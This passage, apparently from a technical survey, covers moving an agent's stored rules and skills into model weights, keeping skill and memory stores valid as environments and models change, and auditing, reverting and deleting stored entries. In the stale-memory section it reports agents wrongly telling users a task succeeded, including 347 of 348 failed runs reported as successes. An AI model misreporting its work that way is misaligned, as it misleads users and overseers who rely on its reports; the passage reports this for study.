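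On tasks that the original system always solved, the version with trained weights outscored the version with new rules by 7.7 points in retail (3.6 to 12.3) and 5.3 in airline (1.3 to 10.5). Tasks picked for their successes usually do a little worse on a rerun, so this gap doesn't show that the rules did much damage. On retail tasks that it had solved in both of two attempts, the original system succeeded in only 88% to 90% of its other attempts, and the version with new rules succeeded in 86%. The rules therefore left reliability roughly unchanged, while training raised it to 92%.

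This also explains why the new rules alone raised retail success without raising the share of tasks solved every time. A system that solves a task with probability $p$ solves it four times in a row with probability $p^4$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.4 adds 40 points to the success rate but only 2.6 points to the chance of four successes. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.97 adds 7 points to the success rate and 23 points to the chance of four successes.

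The test may understate what either part could do alone. The second round of rules addressed mistakes the model made after one round of training, and the final weights were trained alongside the final rules. The test did not include rules developed entirely for the original weights, or weights trained entirely with the original skills. The results also come from one model and one benchmark with simulated customers.

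Each round took 84 hours on four GPUs and cost $260 to $360 for both domains, including the simulated customers. The finished agent cost less than $0.01 per conversation, compared with $0.04 to $0.07 for three frontier models, and no longer scored significantly below them. But there were so few tasks that a real gap could remain undetected.

### Why training with a rule present may not teach it

The researchers used GRPO to train the airline agent while its rules included a copy of the baggage allowance formula. When they took the rules away, the trained agent failed all 28 baggage conversations in which it didn't load the booking skill, just as the original agent had. On six tasks about adding bags, its success rate was 0% both before and after training, compared with 25% for the original weights with the new rules. On eight tasks that required working out a price, the success rate stayed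 at 18.8% after training, while the rules raised it to 53.1%.

The training reward explains this. If the formula is in the context of every attempt that GRPO compares, remembering it can't make one attempt score higher than another. The successful attempts differ in other ways, such as checking the customer's membership level or doing the arithmetic correctly, and training strengthens those habits. GRPO does make the formula itself more likely when the agent writes it out during a successful attempt, but the agent only has to get better at copying it, because the original is always in the context.

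Training raises $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, k)$, the probability of a good action $a$ in situation $s$ with the rule $k$ in the context. Deleting the rule leaves the system with $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which the reward doesn't measure, so any increase in it is a by-product.

Consolidation means training the weights so that the model does the same things without the store that it did with it. Training must therefore leave the stored text out of the model's input but still use it to determine what counts as a good output.

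### Training a model to imitate itself with the text

The most direct way to do this is context distillation. The teacher is the model with the text in its context, and the student is the same model without it. Training reduces the difference between their output probabilities:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s,k)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

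Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. Suppose a note about the logging library makes the teacher 95% sure that the next word is "milliseconds", while the student gives that word 10%. If all other words count as one alternative, the divergence is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.10} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.90} \approx 2.0$$

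At zero, the student answers as if the note were there. SDPO, described earlier, works similarly, but its teacher receives feedback on one attempt instead of a stored text.

*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a prompt in 2021 and called this context distillation. Tian and colleagues note that Yu and colleagues used a similar method in 2024 to move the benefit of a prompting procedure into the weights for tasks with a single question and answer.

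Agents make this harder because each action affects the next situation. A student that learns only from the teacher's runs may never see the situations that its own mistakes create. To address this, *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the student answer first, calculates what the teacher would have done differently at each point in that answer, and repeats the process as the student changes. The method calculates small changes to the weights of a model that answers questions about images, instead of training it. The edited model did better without the added text than the original did with it. Each change uses its own small set of weights, so the operator can remove one and keep the others.

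### Removing skills in stages

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, keep the ordinary reward for completing a task but gradually take away the skills. For ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, training starts with six skill files in the context, continues with at most three, and ends with none. Every ten training steps, the software tests the model on matching tasks with and without each file:

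$$\Delta_k = \text{success with file } k - \text{success without it}$$

The software drops any file that no longer helps and keeps the most useful of the rest, up to the current limit. In the last stage, the model can earn a reward only by succeeding without any files.

With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the trained model completed 87.9% of tasks without skills and 86.3% with them. When Lu and colleagues kept all six skill files in place throughout training, removing them afterwards lowered the completion rate by 12 to 13 points. This comparison is close to a direct test of the explanation for the baggage results, because it used the same skills and changed only the schedule. When the software instead picked the skill files at random, the final model completed only 62.9% of tasks without skills.

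A similar model that trained without any skills reached 78.2%, so the temporary skills helped. But the method doesn't always match a permanent store. On questions that required searching, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 44.4% correctly, while a rival method that kept its skills scored 47.1%.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (*SKILLC*, 2026) run the same task with and without the skill in each training update, then use the comparison to give extra weight to success without the skill. In final tests with no skills available, they report scores 5.5% higher than the best earlier method of this kind on ALFWorld and 4.4% higher on an online shopping benchmark.

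### When the harness also supplies tools

A model can't reproduce a run without its harness if that run depended on tools that are no longer there. Harness-Zero therefore uses the edited harness to correct the student's work while the student operates in a much simpler one, with a single command-line tool. The process has four steps:

1. An automatic editor develops a specialised harness for the task.
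2. The software turns that harness into a private guide. For example, code that blocks a risky action becomes a warning for a reviewer.
3. The student proposes each action in the simple harness. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares it with the guide and either accepts it or replaces it with the smallest correction that the simple harness can carry out.
4. Training teaches the student to imitate the accepted actions. The specialised harness, the guide and the reviewer then all disappear.

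Ye and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on spreadsheets, AppWorld and chemistry problems about which molecules could react to make a given product. The untrained model averaged 23.3% with the simple harness and 41.7% with the specialised harnesses, while the trained model averaged 44.3% with the simple harness. These are single runs on at most 100 test cases per subject, so 41.7% and 44.3% are effectively equal. The trained model used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens than the untrained model with the specialised harness.

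Training preserved more of the gain in some subjects than in others. In spreadsheets and AppWorld, the trained model did better than the original model with the specialised harness. In chemistry, the harness had added 26 points, and training kept 18 of them. That harness contained code for generating and checking answers, as well as knowledge about reactions. Both are harder to learn from 500 examples than a habit of inspecting a file before editing it.

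The chemistry problems also show how much depends on what the student imitates:

| Runs the student learned from | Success of those runs | Student's later success, simple harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12% |
| Stronger model, simple harness | 52.0% | 12% |
| Stronger model, specialised harness | 62.0% | 3% |
| Student, specialised harness | 39.4% | 12% |
| Student, with a reviewer but no guide | 44.2% | 11% |
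| Student, with a reviewer who had the answers | 98.6% | 15% |
| Student, with a reviewer and the guide | 59.4% | 30% |

The student that copied the stronger model's work in the specialised harness kept calling tools that no longer existed. The reviewer that had the answers produced the most successful runs, but mostly taught shortcuts that the student couldn't use later. An operator therefore shouldn't choose training examples by success alone. They must start from situations the student will meet, and each step must be possible with the tools that will remain.

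### Checking before deleting

In ENGRAM, Yang and colleagues separate the decision to train on a record from the decision to remove it. A skill can enter training once the student is good enough at it, or once the store holds at least two successful demonstrations of it. The second condition allows a stronger model to demonstrate a skill the student can't yet perform. The student then trains an adapter with the stored records still in its context.

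Because this training doesn't guarantee that the student can manage alone, the software tests it on reserved examples for each skill. It compares $A^W$, the trained model's score without retrieval, with $A^M$, the original model's score with retrieval. The records can leave the searchable store only if

$$A^W - A^M \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad A^W > \alpha$$

The first condition checks that training has replaced the records well enough, and the second sets a minimum score. In a test on questions that combine several documents, where the minimum was 50%, three of five skills met both conditions. Training improved a fourth skill, handling questions with several answers, but its score was still below the minimum. On the fifth, parsing complex questions, the trained model did worse than the original model had with its records.

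The researchers then compared several ways of removing 600 records after the same training:

| Policy | Records still searchable | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 600 | 71.1 |
| Remove the records of skills that pass the test | 269 | 70.9 |
| Remove the same number at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Remove nearly everything after training | 13 | 66.8 |

Testing allowed 55% of the records to be removed with a loss of about 0.2 points (interval from a 0.6-point loss to a 0.2-point gain). But only 16 of the 600 records were original, and the rest came from the benchmark's official training material, so the result is weak evidence about the messier records of a deployed agent. For agents that take many steps, the reserved examples test single actions, so a model can pass them and still fail a whole task. In a separate experiment on ALFWorld, the trained model completed 85.1%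 of tasks without retrieval and 90.3% when it could still use the store for skills that needed it.

Yang and colleagues archive the removed records instead of deleting them. If a later training run damages a skill, the operator can make that skill's records searchable again.

### A library of small adapters

Consolidation can divide knowledge among separate sets of weights. Kansal and colleagues train a separate adapter for each mistake. After a failure, the agent examines its own run and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. Training on them takes about 90 seconds and produces an adapter of about 85 MB for a model with 27 billion weights. When a new task arrives, software compares its description with those of earlier tasks and loads the adapter for a similar one. If that attempt fails, the software unloads the adapter and the original model tries once more.

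The model is trained to produce the examples without seeing the agent's written reflection. On 165 general assistant tasks, this raised success from 38.8% to 55.8%, a larger gain than from keeping the reflections as text. Part of the gain comes from having several attempts. The agent averaged 2.1 attempts per task, and the untrained agent could solve as many tasks with six.

Tests on unfamiliar tasks give better evidence that the adapters contain reusable lessons. Adapters from the easier assistant tasks raised the success rate on harder ones by 10.5 points. Three adapters from business-operations tasks raised the success rate on other workflows from 75.0% to 87.5%.

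Keeping lessons in a library of separate adapters stops them from overwriting one another, but the system must again retrieve the right one. Kansal and colleagues found that loading the wrong adapter made the agent worse than loading none. They also found that putting all the lessons in one adapter, which avoids the choice, worked less well than using separate adapters. The operator therefore still has to maintain a store, which now contains trained files that nobody can read and an index that determines when to use them.

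### Alternating between edits and training

If both parts keep changing, each affects what the other can learn. With success probability $p$ and $G$ attempts at a task, the chance that all the results are identical, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At a success rate of 2%, 16 attempts give identical results 72% of the time. If a new rule raises the success rate to 30%, that figure falls to 0.3%. In the first airline round, the new rules cut the number of training tasks the agent never solved in four attempts from 71 to 42 out of 300, so GRPO had more to learn from. The number fell only in this round, which repaired the split policy. In the other three cases, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

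Training can also make harness edits more effective, as it did for the maths problems in WHALE. Kim and colleagues found that 96% of Qwen3.5-2B's answers initially hit the length limit. A search for a better harness raised the share of runs with a readable final answer from 0% to 0.6% over 46,080 attempts. After a little training, a search with a tenth as many attempts raised it from 0.8% to 4.4%. It therefore makes sense to start with whichever part is blocking progress. For the airline agent this was the rules, and for the maths agent it was the weights.

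Changing both at the same moment makes results hard to interpret. If the editor tests a new search instruction while training is changing the model, a higher score could come from either. Kim and colleagues therefore hold one part still while they change the other. They also tested how long to spend on each before switching. An epoch is one pass through the training tasks, and in a search step the editor proposes new harnesses and tests them:

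| Schedule | Search questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| All the training, then all the harness search | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| 1.0 epoch, then 10 search steps, repeated | 45.9% | 24.8% |
| 0.6 epochs, then 6 search steps, repeated | 48.3% | 24.8% |
| 0.2 epochs, then 6 search steps, repeated | 50.1% | 28.3% |
| Switch when progress stops | 52.8% | 26.5% |

A long period of training fits the model closely to a harness that the next search will replace. With very short periods of 0.2 epochs and two search steps, the editor accepted a harness that had scored well by luck, the model adapted to it, and the maths run became unstable. Each figure in the table is a run's best score on the test questions, which inflates the results for every schedule and makes small differences between schedules unreliable. But the advantage of alternating over one long pass is large enough to take seriously, at least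 for small models.

*Co-Harness* also alternates between editing the harness and fine-tuning the model on good runs from the latest harness. After two rounds, accuracy on three sets of 30 competition maths problems was an average of 20.4 points higher than with an edited harness and no training. This shows that adding training helped, but not that alternating was better than a single pass. The paper gives three conditions for further rounds to help: edits must improve the runs and not just their format, the model must learn the improvement, and the stronger model must make new kinds of edit worthwhile.

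Other systems adapt the model and harness together so that they fit each other well, but the gain may then be lost if either is replaced. Ye and colleagues cite a study of coding agents by Le and colleagues (2026) in which changing the harness at test time affected scores more than the choice of training method. Even training with feedback from several harnesses didn't improve results in a simple harness that the model hadn't used before.

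### Why some gains moved and others stayed

The airline agent's knowledge stayed in its rules, but Tian and colleagues' adapters improved planning agents even with the original harness. Both experiments trained the model on runs from the edited harness, and their results differ mostly because the models had to learn different things.

The smaller planning model had failed mainly because it got stuck and delivered nothing. Training raised the share of tasks on which it delivered a plan from 55% to 78% with the original harness. Avoiding loops and submitting on time help on almost any task and don't depend on a particular fact. The customer-service agent also kept its better habits without its rules, and its retail success was still 5.7 points higher than before training. It lacked a table of allowances and fees that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

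The results therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Training with a text in the context can strengthen general habits, but does little to make the model memorize details that it can look up. *SKILL0* adds that the model may rely on the text even for procedures if the text is always available, and that removing the text during training can move those procedures into the weights. Nobody has tried this with the baggage formula. It might work, but the training tasks would have to cover every membership level and cabin, since models often learn a fact without learning what follows from it.

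### What to train in and what to leave editable

In *From History to State*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's knowledge by how often it changes. For each family of similar tasks, such as shopping on one site, they train an adapter that holds the procedure. After every action, ordinary code updates a short text that holds the current state, such as the item the agent has chosen and the options it still has to select. With Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 89.6% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. Its prompts averaged 180 tokens per step, compared with 1,300 for a standard agent that rereads its instructions and history.

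For the log agent, the same reasoning gives this division:

| Item | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The habit of checking the log version, running the parser and checking the result | Weights, once the procedure is stable | The agent uses it every day, and there are many good runs to learn from |
| Field names and units | Store | They change whenever the logging software does |
| The parser | Store, as code | It has to give the same exact result every time |
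| Alert thresholds and house rules | Store | People need to read and correct them |
| Progress on today's report | Context | It is useless tomorrow |
| A lesson from one unusual failure | Store, or its own adapter if text doesn't work | One case is a poor reason to change every answer |

A procedure is worth training into the weights only if the agent uses it often enough to justify the training. The operator also needs tasks that test whether the agent can carry out the procedure without its written text in the context. Before deleting the text, the operator should run the old and new weights on these tasks, each with and without it. If the new weights without the text match the old weights with it, the text can be removed from the context. If the new weights do well only with the text, training has taught the agent to use the text better, and the text has to stay.

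## Keeping the store valid when the environment or the model changes

A store that once passed all its tests can later fail even though nobody has edited it. The logging software may have changed, so that the store's notes describe an outdated format. Or the operator may have switched to a new model, so that the notes are still true but no longer suit the model that uses them. These problems need separate maintenance because correcting an outdated field name should help any model, but deleting an instruction that the new model doesn't need may make the old one perform worse.

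### How a good skill becomes worse than none

*When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) tested two models in four task settings before and after the environment changed. After the change, skills that had previously helped could lower performance by more than 10 percentage points, or raise the cost of a run by nearly 40%, compared with using no skill. Sometimes the agent still completed as many tasks, but the skill saved it less work. The harm depended on which details were out of date and whether the agent could make up for them from what it observed.

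Agents often fail to notice such changes. For *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, a field named `attendees` in one version of the calendar was named `guests` in the other. An agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on the other, which accepted outdated requests without an error. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote `attendees` as before, even though a tool definition in its context listed `guests`. The calendar stored a meeting with no participants, and the model told the user that the meeting was scheduled.

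When the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning, six models succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. Agents with experience mostly stopped checking the documentation, searching it before their first change in at most 6% of runs. Their own reports were also an unreliable way to detect failure, since with complete documentation the agent reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

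Xu and colleagues then tried several additions to the context of agents with outdated experience:

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| A notice that the service has changed | 50% | – |
| An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | – |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
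| An instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Reading back the result is the best choice when the documentation may be incomplete, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. The tests used simple services and a minimal harness, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

Agents may recover from a failure without fixing its cause. Assunção (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, gave two models 22 maintenance tasks with outdated, corrected or missing instructions in a file that coding agents read in every session. With one outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two extra tool calls per run, a third more than with the correct command. The other cases showed no detectable difference. The agents generally got past the immediate failure, but none corrected the file in any of the 732 runs.

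### Repairing only what has changed

Soatto's remedy, selective maintenance, starts with checks saved from successful runs:

1. The software repeats these checks in the current environment, without calling a model.
2. If a result differs, it determines whether the difference conflicts with anything in the skill.
3. It repairs the affected part and tests the repair.
4. If a local repair isn't enough, it rebuilds the skill.

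Suppose a saved check for the log agent uses a parser that reads a field named `latency`, but the field is named `duration` in today's log. The editor changes that one name in the parser. If the log has only gained a field that the parser ignores, the editor doesn't need to change anything. If the whole log has a new structure, the editor has to write a new parser.

The system is not told what has changed. In the best cases, maintenance raised accuracy by 67 points and cut the number of steps by 37% compared with continuing to use the outdated skill. An outdated skill can be worse than none, so the gain over having no skill may be much smaller.

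The method depends on what the checks cover. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robot program that succeeded 94.4% of the time in unfamiliar starting positions but only 9% of the time after the camera moved, because the program relied on a particular camera position without checking it. A check that `duration` contains a number will still pass when the unit changes from seconds to milliseconds. A better check would compare some durations with the start and end times in the log.

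The tests can also become outdated. *Skill-V* (2026), which compares proposed skill changes with past runs, acknowledges that those runs may no longer be correct if the environment's rules change. An old test could then reject a correct repair, so the operator has to review the tests along with the skills.

Repairing skills is still hard with official descriptions of what changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tests whether agents can update skills after new releases of the software they describe. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that the test covers 105 releases and 1,158 skills, and that the best of six agents scored 69.7% on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken updates.

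### Old facts next to new ones

An append-only memory saves each new fact and keeps the old ones available. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, compared it with no memory and with their own system, TEPA, which withdraws contradicted entries. In their main test the agent had to choose the right tool, and the right choice changed without notice. Each of 50 simulated sequences had 160 tasks, divided into a stable phase, a phase of light changes, a full reversal and a return to the original conditions. A second test ran real tools on files, and a third used changing user preferences. These were the success rates during the full reversal:

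| Test | Append-only memory | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Running tools on files | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 13.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |

If retrieval returns an outdated value with probability $\xi$ and the agent follows it with probability $\eta$, the outdated value adds $\xi\eta$ to the error rate. The agent does worse with the memory than without it when this increase exceeds the reduction in errors from entries that are still correct.

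Fixed programs made the choices in these three tests instead of a language model, so the tests compare rules for managing memory, not the behaviour of real agents. Language models can make the same mistake, though. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an agent that retrieved both an outdated value and the current one sometimes used the outdated one, averaged the two or asked which was right.

TEPA gives each entry a key, which identifies its subject, and a value. It counts the evidence for the value ($s$) and against it ($f$), and estimates the value's reliability as

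$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA withdraws an entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under that rule alone, an entry with 20 past successes would stay in the store after 48 failures. TEPA therefore also withdraws an entry when its recent success rate falls below 34%, based on at least three results. It archives withdrawn entries and can restore them if conditions change back.

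This mechanism isn't always necessary. On a question-answering test that stated each new fact outright, replacing the old value scored 89.0%, the same as TEPA, while append-only memory scored 58.3%. Replacement failed in the tool tests because the system saved only successful choices, so the old choice stayed until another one worked. Over the whole sequence of preference tasks, TEPA did no better than having no memory. Withdrawing old entries removed the harm they caused, but the remaining memory gave no measurable benefit.

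Within a single task, keeping the full record can be better than overwriting it. In *AMBER* (2026), web agents with append-only notes repeated a rejected action an average of 1.29 times, compared with 1.95 for agents that overwrote their notes. The log agent should therefore record failed attempts while it works on a report, but replace the old field name in the store it uses tomorrow.

### A procedure for upkeep

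Entries are easier to maintain if they include what they depend on. This is an invented example:

```yaml
subject: payments log / duration unit
value: milliseconds
assumes: logging library version 5 or later
evidence: release notes and sample log, 2026-10-02
check: compare 20 durations with start and end times
last_confirmed: 2026-12-01
recheck_by: 2026-12-11
replaces: "seconds" (archived)
used_by: parse_log, alert_thresholds
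```

The entry should record which outside facts it assumes and how it relies on them. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing monitors detect changed values without checking what those values do in a skill. A new library version matters to this note only if it affects the unit.

**Entries should have dates for rechecking.** If a log format changes about four times a year at unpredictable times, a note about it has roughly a 10% chance of being wrong after ten days and a 63% chance after 90. When an entry's date passes, the software should run the check or ask a person to confirm the entry. It shouldn't delete an entry just for being old, because many old facts are still true.

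When a new value arrives, the software should look for an active entry about the same property of the same thing and replace it. Similar wording is a poor guide because contradictory sentences can be almost identical, such as "durations are in seconds" and "durations are in milliseconds". *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that contradictions resemble the original statement more than duplicates do, as measured by the vectors that retrieval software uses to compare meaning.

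**When a stored value changes, whatever depends on it also needs checking.** For example, a new unit also affects the alert thresholds. *PACMI* (2026), a system that follows recorded dependencies, made three errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative.

When a value changes, the store should archive the old one, because an engineer may later need to know, for example, why October's report used seconds. In *PACMI*'s experiments, a system that rewrote memories in place found all the outdated entries but correctly answered only 42% of questions about earlier values.

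Pruning means removing entries that may still be true but no longer seem worth keeping. Counting how often the agent uses each entry can help, but it can also lead to deleting important entries that are rarely needed. If the agent needs a note once a year on average, at random times, there is a 78% chance that it won't need the note in any given 90 days, so a rule that deletes everything unused for 90 days would probably remove it.

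Models can also delete too much. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a memory system in which a model compared each new statement with the five most similar stored facts and decided whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. The model deleted facts about subjects that the new statement didn't concern. For 13.3% of the facts tested, no version remained in the search results.

Before removing an entry, the operator should run the tasks that depend on it, including at least one rare case, with and without the entry. If no such test exists, the operator can move the entry to an archive that the agent can still search, so that it no longer takes up space in every context. Rules that prevent serious damage should stay, even if the agent rarely needs them.

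### What carries over to another model

Stored code can transfer well when the new model only has to call it. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code write programs for a simulated two-armed robot and froze the ones that passed a strict exam. On new arrangements of objects, three of these skills succeeded in 148 of 150 trials when run without any model, and in 147 when called by a cheap DeepSeek model that saw only their descriptions. But Claude Code never produced a passing program for three of the seven tasks, so the result applies only to tasks that code could already handle.

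How much written experience helps depends more on the model that uses it. Bai and colleagues cite another robot system, EmbodiedEvo, whose stored skills and lessons raised the success rate with GPT-6 Astra by 21.67 points, from 8.50% to 30.17%. The same skills and lessons added 8.86 and 5.50 points with two other models.

*SimSkill* (2026) adds skills, memory and control instructions to Claude Code for traffic simulation. With Qwen3.7-Max, it solved 23 tasks in its first benchmark, compared with 13 for plain Claude Code. With GLM-5.2, it solved one fewer task than plain Claude Code, but the store was still useful because it lowered the median cost by about 31% and the median time by about 52%.

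In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) studied playbooks, which are short procedures that a stronger model derived from an agent's past runs. They gave the same text to other models without revising it. In the household game ALFWorld, the playbooks raised success by up to 23.6 points when the models always chose their most probable token.

Results were less encouraging on customer-service tasks. Only one of 135 combinations of playbook, model and type of service showed a statistically significant change in success after correction for multiple comparisons. The others may have had small effects, but each had too few tasks to detect them. On average, a playbook did 1.7 points better in the service it came from than in others. In one task chosen as an illustration, a playbook from telecom support led an airline agent to send an unnecessary certificate,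 and success fell from 62% to 12%.

A playbook can also stop working well when only the settings change. One research playbook came from runs with a context limit of about 32,000 tokens. When Qwen3-32B used it with a 128,000-token limit, it made an average of 24.7 tool calls per question, compared with 10.4 without the playbook. It often repeated the same search and took longer to submit an answer. A new playbook written from runs with the new limit raised the average to 36.1 calls, with no clear change in accuracy. A store rewritten for a new setup therefore needs testing too.

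### Why a new model may need a different store

Some instructions make up for a weakness in the old model. Osmani (2026), in *Audit your Agent files*, recommends regularly reviewing a coding agent's instructions because models and harnesses improve while the old text remains. Removing unneeded text also saves money. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that loading a skill's full text increased token use by 37% to 57%.

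Whether a new model still needs a skill depends on how well it does without it. *Beyond Gain* (2026) points out that the difference between scores with and without a skill can be misleading. The difference is zero whether the model scores 95% both ways or 10% both ways, but in the first case the skill is probably unnecessary, while in the second the model still needs help that the skill isn't providing.

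An instruction that works for one model at one sampling setting may also be unreliable with another model or setting. In Lin, Sun and Zhang's experiments, a detailed ALFWorld playbook raised Qwen2.5-7B's success by 6.9 points when the model always chose the most probable token, but lowered it by 16.0 points when token choice was slightly random. The larger Qwen2.5-32B gained 9.9 and 16.3 points in those two settings, respectively.

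Training can fit a model to particular tools. The Harness-Zero chemistry model, for example, kept calling tools that were no longer available. *SimSkill* lists compatibility with Claude Code as one reason its benefit varies between models. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that the harness also controls how an agent finds and loads skills. A model moved to a new harness may therefore appear to ignore the store because the new harness presents it differently.

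Training can prepare a model for tool changes, but the evidence is limited. Xu and colleagues cite ToolEVO, which trains models to adapt when a changed interface returns an explicit error. This doesn't cover the harder case where a service accepts the old request but does the wrong thing. An adapter that has learned an old tool name is also harder to correct than a note in the store, and it usually needs retraining for a new base model.

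### Testing a model upgrade

The operator can separate these effects by running both models with the old store, an empty store and a revised store, while keeping the harness, tools, tasks and time limits the same. The empty store should still include the basic tools and any rules needed for safety, because nobody would deploy a system without them.

The revision needs its own development tasks and the usual gates for new edits. Simply asking the new model to tidy the old text is risky, because it may drop expert advice it wouldn't have written itself. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) cites research in which model-written data-science skills worked no better than the task prompt alone.

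Suppose the log agent attempts 200 held-out tasks once in each condition. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Empty store | Old store | Revised store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 52% | 84% | 71% |
| New model | 78% | 80% | 91% |

With an empty store, the new model's success rate is 26 points higher than the old model's. The old store adds 32 points for the old model and only 2 for the new one. If the operator had changed only the model and kept the old store, success would have fallen from 84% to 80%, and the upgrade would have looked slightly harmful.

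It would still be a mistake to delete the old store. Splitting the new model's tasks into two groups of 100 explains the small gain:

| New model's tasks | Empty store | Old store | Revised store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need local facts, such as units | 64% | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks covered by old planning instructions | 92% | 70% | 92% |

The facts raise the score by 26 points and the planning instructions lower it by 22. The revised store keeps the facts and removes those instructions. Across all 200 tasks, chance alone would typically move the difference between two scores by about 4 points, so the apparent drop from 84% to 80% may not be real. The new model's 11-point gain from the revision is much harder to explain by chance.

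Other patterns call for different action:

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The revision helps both models | The old store was outdated or badly written | Check its facts and assumptions |
| The revision helps only the new model | The old text didn't suit that model | Keep a separate version for each model |
| The new model does equally well with an empty store | It may not need the stored material | Compare costs and test rare cases before pruning |
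| The new model does badly with every store | The model may be weaker or may not suit the harness | Try it in the harness its developer recommends |

The operator should also compare the number of calls, the cost and how often runs reach the time limit, since a store can change these without changing the success rate. If the new model comes with a new harness, it's best to test both models in both harnesses first, because otherwise a difference in results could come from either the model or the harness.

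In the invented example, the best choice is the new model with the revised store. But the old model scores 13 points lower with the revised store than with the old one, so an operator who has to switch back to the old model also has to restore the old store.

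## Auditing, securing and undoing changes

People claim that a store has several advantages over weights: an operator can restore an earlier version or delete a record, the store is easier to read, its effects are easier to trace, and an edit affects only the tasks it concerns. Each claim is partly true, but the exceptions affect how an operator should run the system.

### Reading entries and tracing their effects

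Anyone can read a note to see what the agent is instructed to do, which isn't possible with an adapter. But reading the entries one by one doesn't reveal how they will act together. Suppose the log agent has one rule to use yesterday's figure when today's is missing, and another to send an alert only when today's figure differs from yesterday's by more than 20%. Both rules are reasonable, but if an outage stops the logging, the agent fills in yesterday's figure, finds no difference and sends no alert. A store of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, so reviewers can't find every such combination by reading.

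To trace a wrong answer, an engineer can look up which stored entries were in the context, remove one and rerun the task several times. With an adapter, the engineer can only test all of the learned changes together. Tracing an answer through a store often fails, though, where a model has summarized older notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent state, points out that a summary can do well on tests of recall even after losing the sources of its claims.

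Software can record those sources as the model writes. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) compares two ways to do it. The first lists everything in the model's context at the time, which includes many items that had no influence but can't miss one that did. The second lists only the three items closest in meaning to the new entry, which is easier to review but may leave out the item that supplied a crucial detail.

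### Reverting an edit

A version history lets an engineer restore any earlier text exactly. Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works. That count combines restoring stored text, undoing a half-finished task and, most rarely, reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

Reverting one entry can break others. Suppose version 9 of the log parser returns milliseconds, and someone has since rewritten the alert thresholds in milliseconds. Going back to version 8, which returns seconds, leaves every threshold a thousand times too high. Restoring the whole store to its state before version 9 avoids the mismatch but discards every good edit made since. It's safer to revert only the parser and use the store's dependency records to find what else needs retesting.

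Rollback can also repeat an action. Ding and colleagues describe work by Zheng and colleagues on agents that restart from a saved checkpoint. After restarting, the agent may word its request slightly differently, so the receiving service treats it as new and a payment goes through twice. Software that rolls back the store therefore has to keep its record of completed outside actions.

Deleting a rule does not remove an adapter that was trained with the rule in the context. The customer-service agent described earlier kept its better habits when the researchers took its rules away, and a bad rule could also leave bad habits. For example, if a rule lets the agent skip a confirmation, and attempts that skip it earn the reward, training makes the agent more likely to skip it even without the rule. The record for each adapter should therefore include the store version it was trained with, so that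 an operator who withdraws a harmful rule knows which adapters to retest or remove. Removing an adapter is simple if the operator has kept the original weights.

### Deleting a record and everything made from it

When a user asks a system to forget something private, archiving the entry is not enough. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, which makes an entry less likely to come up, from deletion, which changes what remains stored or recoverable. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) extends the definition of deletion to everything derived from the original entry.

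Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an assistant a new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code, and a week later it writes a profile based on the summary. Deleting the original message leaves the code in all three, and perhaps also in the search index and last night's backup. Ameur and colleagues also found that mem0, an open-source memory system, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

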